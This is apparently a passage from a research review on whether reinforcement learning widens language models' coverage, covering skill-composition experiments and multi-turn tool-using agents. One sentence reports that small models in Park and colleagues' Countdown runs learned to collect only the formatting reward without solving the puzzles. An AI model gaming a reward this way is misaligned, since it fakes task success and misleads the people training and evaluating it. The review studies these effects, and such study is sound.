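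| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability when the training problems are at its "edge of competence", meaning that the model usually fails them on the first attempt but can solve them if given many attempts. Easier problems leave little to learn, and on much harder ones the model rarely produces a correct solution to reward.

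Much of the dispute over coverage could come from how common the tested tasks are in pretraining data. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which are common in that data, while the studies that found expansion used tasks that are rare in it. Both findings could then fit the same view of reinforcement learning.

However, a small increase in a very low success rate can raise pass@128 a lot, so the results for 15 to 20 operations show expansion at 128 attempts but do not show it for every practical number of attempts.

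Zhang and colleagues found that mid-training, here meaning more next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, also helped models solve harder problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training with only a little reinforcement learning worked best on first attempts at problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the hardest problems benefited from more reinforcement learning.

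### Which skills have to come first

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on easy and hard problems in one story setting, plus a small, varying share of simple two-operation problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve problems in it. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

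Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar condition using factual questions about invented people. A model asked what the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor does for a living might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the business partner from training. This combines two skills, using facts in the prompt and recalling facts from memory.

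The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on the two skills separately or on the combined questions. The table gives the model's accuracy on combined questions before any reinforcement learning. A path is a sequence of relations, such as business partner followed by occupation.

| Fine-tuned on | Paths seen in training | New paths from familiar relations | Paths with an unfamiliar relation |
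|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model fine-tuned on combined questions did far better on familiar relations but worse on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then improved that model very little, but nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the two skills separately. When Cheng and colleagues left out either skill, the model generalised poorly after reinforcement learning.

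The effect of reinforcement learning on coverage also depended on the starting point. The gain remained at 512 attempts for the model that had learned the skills separately, but for the model fine-tuned on combined questions, the coverage curves before and after reinforcement learning met by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills in the first case and only amplifies existing ones in the second.

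A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the second result, because that model still failed more than 80% of the questions with unfamiliar relations. In the first result, the model answered about a quarter of the combined questions with new paths before reinforcement learning, so it could sometimes join the two skills and the result does not show a skill appearing from nothing. The lasting gap at 512 attempts shows that training widened the set of questions on which the model could join them.

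### Longer chains and new combinations

A problem that nests a third function is new, but solving it may only require repeating a procedure once more. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticise Yuan and colleagues and others for treating composition as a matter of longer chains. They distinguish length generalisation (solving larger problems) from compositional generalisation (combining known operations in a new arrangement without making the problem larger).

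They tested this on Countdown by describing each solution as a shape, such as A/B + C for 9/3 + 1. They removed every puzzle with that shape from the training data, along with the four-number shapes built from it, such as A/B + C + D. After GRPO on the remaining three- and four-number puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the missing shapes correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

The base model could already write all of these shapes, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as training allowed. So the model had to learn when to use each shape. Park and colleagues do not say whether that counts as sharpening or discovery, and "very rarely" is consistent with both.

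In Park and colleagues' runs, a correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1 even if it was wrong, and small models often learned to earn only that reward without learning to solve the puzzles. Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs, so their results apply only to successful training and don't show how often training succeeds.

The arrangement of operations affected difficulty even when the number of operations stayed the same. Among four-number solutions whose last operation was division, the 1.5B model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another pair, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression with the other three, as in 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. To write that solution from left to right, the model has to start dividing 8 before it has written the expression that makes the division useful.

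*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single data-structure operations with practice on sequences of them. A single-operation problem might ask for the list [1, 2, 3] after inserting 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence problem might add two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

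He et al. found that, with the same number of training steps, reinforcement learning on single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences of them, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and maintained or improved it on single operations. They found this pattern in models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

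On tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, the two kinds of training left models about equally good at single operations. Small errors do add up over a long sequence, but better single steps cannot be the main reason for the difference here. He et al. suggest that training on sequences also exposes the model to intermediate states that single-operation practice doesn't cover.

The contrast was greatest when the model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results. All the models handled the single operations almost perfectly, but the one trained only on those operations had near-zero accuracy on the larger merging problems. These experiments measured accuracy rather than coverage, so they show what kind of practice helps but not what the base model could solve in many attempts.

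### A disagreement about learning to compose

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not teach composition from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

The problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around to 0 after 10, and replace the numbers with symbols whose meanings change from problem to problem. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In an inversion problem, it receives the result and must find the starting number. A composition problem chains several of these, with the answer to one part appearing in the next.

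Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on evaluation and inversion problems, one with some two-part compositions and one without. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on compositions of three to five parts. The version fine-tuned on two-part compositions improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the individual parts.

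| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
| Supervised examples | about 116,000 | 2,048 |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | 50,000, with at most two functions | 1,024, with three to five parts |
| Answers sampled per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | No | Yes |
| Chance of guessing the answer | Practically zero | about 9% |

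Model size, the penalty and the number of problems cannot be the whole explanation, because they were the same in both versions that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested, and one of them learned. Cheng and colleagues also used a 1.5B Qwen model and found large gains without any combined questions in the supervised data.

A more likely explanation is how often each model succeeded when reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which their model could already sometimes handle. Cheng and colleagues' model answered about a third of the combined questions on familiar paths. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts. Those may have been beyond what Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence, and two-part examples would have brought them within reach.

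Guessing could have made the problem worse. With only 11 possible answers, a group of eight random guesses contains at least one right answer 53% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came with it. On the string problems, a correct answer almost always means that the model followed every function, so the reward rarely reinforces faulty reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, but it is easy to test by starting reinforcement learning on two-part problems with many more possible answers.

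Two workshop papers also emphasise what happened before reinforcement learning. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs from a fixed set of basic operations. They found that SFT taught composition when its examples could not be solved by a shortcut, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to greater depth. A handful of these examples was more effective than a set ten times larger whose examples allowed shortcuts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* is more favourable to reinforcement learning, but reports that new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised the basic skills into working procedures.

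### Methods that the model has never seen

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether a model can find a method it has never been shown, which is different from learning to combine known steps. They controlled which methods appeared in the supervised solutions. Forward solutions apply the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. Backward solutions start from the result and undo the operations, which suits inversion problems. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but the less suitable one requires harder algebra.

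The model was fine-tuned on problems with 2 to 5 steps and then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9 steps. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Methods in the supervised solutions | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
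| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

When the model could initially use only the unsuitable method, it scored little better than guessing before and after training, and it never learned the other method. When it could use both, it quickly learned to pick the right one for each problem, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. This produced most of the improvement. It is a form of sharpening, because the model already used both methods but picked between them at random.

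The rise from 38.9% to 96.0% is different, because that model had only one method to choose from. Reinforcement learning made it much better at carrying out that method on longer problems, but only when the training problems were harder. When reinforcement learning used problems with 2 to 5 steps, accuracy on the longer inversion problems fell to 25.6%, which supports the idea of training at the edge of competence.

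*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine skills and use new methods on mathematics problems generated from templates. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that included no combined problems, and the results of He and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different strategy. Training on combined problems may help models combine skills, but there is less reason to expect it to help them find new strategies.

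### Does a new combination count as a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining abilities it already has. They compare this to how people build complex skills out of simpler ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe progress from two-part to five-part problems as improving an existing pattern, so the two teams would give different names to the same change in a model.

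In the string experiment, a model that applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time failed on most pairs, so knowing the functions did not automatically give it the ability to combine them. For language models, this undermines the argument that combining functions is not a new skill because anyone who knows two functions and can follow instructions can already apply them in turn. It is still unknown whether the model lacked the ability or the fine-tuning only suppressed it.

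Coverage describes these results more precisely than the word "skill" does. Yuan and colleagues' Level 5 result shows expansion at 1,024 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues' result on the hardest problems shows expansion at 128. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model that learned to choose between two methods shows mostly sharpening. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning supplying a missing component or producing a method unrelated to what the model had already learned.

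### From synthetic tasks to natural problems

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills are harder to separate outside a synthetic task. A geometry proof has no predefined list of component skills, and a released model has already been trained on many combinations of them. Researchers can still find problems at the edge of the model's competence by sampling each problem many times and selecting those it solves occasionally. But they cannot tell whether an occasional success comes from combining skills or from remembering a similar solution.

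*Composition-RL* (2026) brings the idea closer to ordinary training by joining existing problems with checkable answers, so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second problem. After reinforcement learning on two-problem chains, a 4B model scored 69.4% on three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after training the same way on separate problems. The 8B, 14B and 30B models gained 10 to 27 points.

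Higher accuracy on individual problems could explain the gain without any improvement in composition. If success on each problem in a chain were independent, a rise in accuracy per problem from 74% to 88.5% would produce the same increase, from about 40% to 69%. Measuring accuracy on the individual problems inside the chains would help separate the two explanations. The result is also not evidence of expansion, because the scores are averages over single attempts and the model trained on separate problems already solved two fifths of the chains.

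Evidence from other natural tasks is still preliminary. In a pilot study, He and colleagues found signs that training on single tool calls transfers poorly to tasks that need several. Park and colleagues studied formal proofs by a 32B model. Proofs with most of the work in the second of two subtasks made up 35% of the model's supervised training data but 29% of its output after reinforcement learning. This drop is consistent with the difficulty models have with late, complex expressions in Countdown. But the developers had not released the model from before reinforcement learning, so Park and colleagues compared the output with the training data instead and could not tell which training stage caused the drop.

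## Agents that use tools over several turns

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote its whole answer from the prompt alone. An agent instead repeatedly writes a tool call, such as a search query or a piece of code, and uses the returned result to write its next step. Two studies from 2026 report that reinforcement learning widens the coverage of such agents, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it narrows coverage on single-turn mathematics.

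### Why more attempts may not replace a tool call

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director. It can search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. Unless it already knows the name, it needs the result of the first search to write the second query. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't follow up on what it finds, even over 64 attempts.

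Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove an extreme version of this. If a solution needs a random string of m bits that only a tool can return, a model with the tool can get it in one call, while a model without the tool guesses it with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The proof compares the same model with and without a tool. Base and trained agents normally have the same tools, so the proof shows why interaction matters but not whether training adds coverage.

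### Counting attempts and rounds separately

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. They estimate it separately for each T with the usual pass@k formula. When T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

Comparing an agent before and after training, with the number of turns T fixed and the number of attempts k increasing, shows whether training made it more reliable or able to solve new questions. The trained agent's lead should shrink as k grows if it only became more reliable, and persist if it can solve new questions. Varying T then shows how much of the result depends on interaction.

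Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 200 HotPotQA questions, each of which draws on two paragraphs of text. Half were bridge questions, like the one about the director, where the second search depends on the first. The rest were comparison questions, where the agent can look up two named things in either order. Each search returned the best match among ten paragraphs, and the model earned the reward only if its answer matched the key almost exactly. They also trained a second model with SFT on example searches for the same 200 questions.

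They tested each model on 100 new questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question. These are the results with up to five searches per attempt:

| Questions | Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Bridge | After GRPO | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Bridge | After SFT | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
| Comparison | Base | 18.6% | 43.4% | 69.0% | 82% |
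| Comparison | After GRPO | 27.8% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 86% |
| Comparison | After SFT | 39.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% | 85% |

On bridge questions, the GRPO agent started 2.8 points behind the base agent and finished 4 points ahead, and its lead was still widening at k = 64. On comparison questions, its lead peaked at about 17 points and then shrank to 4, a pattern that looks mostly like sharpening. On 100 MATH-500 problems without a tool, the two models had equal coverage.

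The bridge result rests on very few questions. The GRPO agent solved five that the base agent did not and failed one that the base agent solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about 11% of the time. When Zhai and colleagues simulated repeat tests from the measured success rates, the 95% ranges overlapped, at two to eight questions gained and one to five lost. They also write that the base agent could not solve the gained questions in any number of attempts, but 64 attempts cannot establish that.

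The evidence that GRPO beat SFT on bridge questions is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine that the SFT agent did not, and the SFT agent solved one that the GRPO agent did not. SFT also made the agent's searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the SFT agent tried 14.7 different sequences of queries on average, compared with 40.1 for the base agent and 45.5 for the GRPO agent.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the contrast to the learning signal, because both runs used the same questions. But the SFT examples followed a template that searched for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, which an agent often cannot know in advance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) shows that the kind of example can matter a great deal. It fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B model to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. The model's pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 72.9% after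 training on complete recorded sessions, and 22.2% after training on written solutions with tool calls spliced in. The loss of coverage in Zhai and colleagues' SFT run may therefore come from its templated examples rather than from SFT in general.

### What the number of searches adds

The next table gives the bridge results for different numbers of searches.

| Searches allowed | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 64 | GRPO, k = 1 | GRPO, k = 64 |
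|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 3% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 67% | 27.2% | 71% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 76% | 32.7% | 80% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77% | 33.5% | 81% |

Both agents solved more questions in a single attempt with one search than in 64 attempts without search. The base agent solved ten times as many and the GRPO agent three times as many, so extra sampling did not make up for the lack of search. The second search mattered less than the film example suggests. The base agent solved two thirds of the bridge questions with one search per attempt, perhaps because some queries found the second paragraph directly.

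Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO expands coverage specifically where the agent must chain searches. They read the base agent's attempts at the five gained questions and found that it usually reached the first paragraph but then wrote a poor second query. The scores support that conclusion less well, because at k = 64 the GRPO agent's lead was as large with one search, where no chaining is possible, as with five. Comparison questions, which don't need chaining, also had five gains and one loss.

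### Recovery over longer tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used longer tasks and more of them. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which could already follow instructions, on four tasks:

- FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid.
- DeepCoder-MT, where it submits programs and sees test results.
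- BFCL, a test of tool calling.
- InterCode-SQL, where it queries databases.

The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This also held for two other training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Their lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4B model solved within eight attempts. The last column is for a model trained with a different turn limit for each task, a method Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix.

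| Task (full limit) | All turns, base → GRPO | A quarter of the turns, base → GRPO | A quarter of the turns, BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 61.6% → 72.4% | 30.3% → 28.7% | 37.6% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 48.3% → 59.0% | 34.0% → 29.2% | 38.1% |
| BFCL (24) | 26.4% → 30.2% | 3.0% → 2.5% | 8.5% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 33.5% → 46.0% | 23.1% → 23.1% | 28.9% |

Some tasks become impossible with so few turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many remained solvable and found that both models could have solved many more than they did. BudgetMix matched or slightly beat ordinary GRPO when all the turns were available, so the weakness under tight limits seems to come from always training with a generous limit.

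To find out what had improved, the researchers put the base and trained 4B models in the same situation partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model chose a better action than the base model in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. After a planted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also completed more tasks after these mistakes, 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT and 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake. Its actions tended to be worse than the base model's early in a task and better later on.

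Recovering better from mistakes can widen an agent's coverage without any new kind of action. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If any mistake makes the attempt fail, the agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is 0.3%. If it learns to repair half of its mistakes, it gets through each step 95% of the time, and its pass@128 is 53%. Repairs take extra turns, which would explain why the lead disappears when the agent has few turns.

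Zhu and colleagues' probability analysis is consistent with this. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but it assigned whole successful runs a much lower probability than the trained model did. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a model on average gives its own text a higher probability than another model does.

### Invalid calls and early stopping

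An untrained agent can also fail because it writes tool calls that the software cannot run, or because it stops before the task is done. Neither study reports how often its agents' calls were valid, and neither gave the base agent a better prompt or worked examples. Zhai and colleagues used one prompt without examples for every agent, and Zhu and colleagues tested both models with the prompt used in training.

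On single-turn mathematics, a large k hides most formatting failures, but over many turns these failures compound. If a task needs ten valid calls in a row and an agent formats each one correctly half the time, all ten will be valid in only one of 1,024 attempts on average, and its pass@128 is at most 12%. Training that raised the rate per call to 99% would raise the maximum success rate on a single attempt to 90%, so the agent would appear to have expanded its coverage even if it had learned only the syntax.

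Other work shows that such failures can be common. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) tracked agents learning household and shopping tasks. The share of valid actions rose sharply in the first training steps and then levelled off. Small Llama models produced no valid runs until they had extra training on examples of agent behaviour. In *AgentRL* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the share of household tasks that a 14B Qwen model ran to completion from 7.0% to 92.6%. Before training, 68% of its runs hit the step limit. In one task the developers examined, the untrained model kept trying to act without calling the required tool, but it also made a strategic error by searching only the cabinets for a saltshaker.

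Changing the prompt can produce most of the gain measured after reinforcement learning. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. It scored 22.7% with the benchmark's default prompt and 37.2% with a prompt that used a different call syntax and included instructions to stop once the request was complete and to retry after errors. After reinforcement learning, it scored 39.4%. The prompt therefore accounts for 14.5 of the 16.7 points gained, and the remaining 2.2 are within the variation of up to about 3 points that Liu and colleagues saw between random seeds. Repeating the default prompt to match the longer one's length had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the instructions rather than the added length.

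Zhu and colleagues used the same model and benchmark and found that GRPO led by 3.8 points when all turns were available. A better prompt could plausibly have closed a gap of that size, although their scores count success within eight attempts and so are not directly comparable.

Some results from both studies suggest that invalid calls are not the main explanation. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the base agent did run searches on the five gained questions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the base model caught up when turns were scarce, which is when wasting turns on invalid calls should have hurt it most. Bad calls still played some part. When both models continued from the same failed BFCL calls, the trained model corrected 41.4% and the base model 27.2%.

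Stopping at the wrong time is harder to rule out. Zhu and colleagues found that the base agent gained less from extra turns than the trained agent, as it would if it often stopped too early. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the base agent's first-attempt score on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two searches allowed to 18.6% with five, although it was free to stop after two. The GRPO agent's score fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Its whole first-attempt lead at five searches could therefore come from stopping at better times.

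Without these checks, the two studies show that trained agents solve more tasks under the prompts and limits tested, but not that the base agents lacked the necessary strategies. Testing whether they did would require rerunning the base agents with stronger prompts at every k and T, and recording how many of their calls were valid and how each run ended.

Formatting is a less likely explanation for gains when the agent could already use its tools before reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* started with models that had learned tool calling from recorded sessions, and two of its three training recipes still raised both average accuracy and pass@32 on the AIME by more than 10 points. The third recipe, which kept the model closer to its starting point, lowered pass@32, so access to a tool does not guarantee wider coverage.

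*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 runs that a coding agent had failed before reinforcement learning. The median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, so the agent could already operate its tools. After training, the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98, so the agent's higher scores did not come from working longer.
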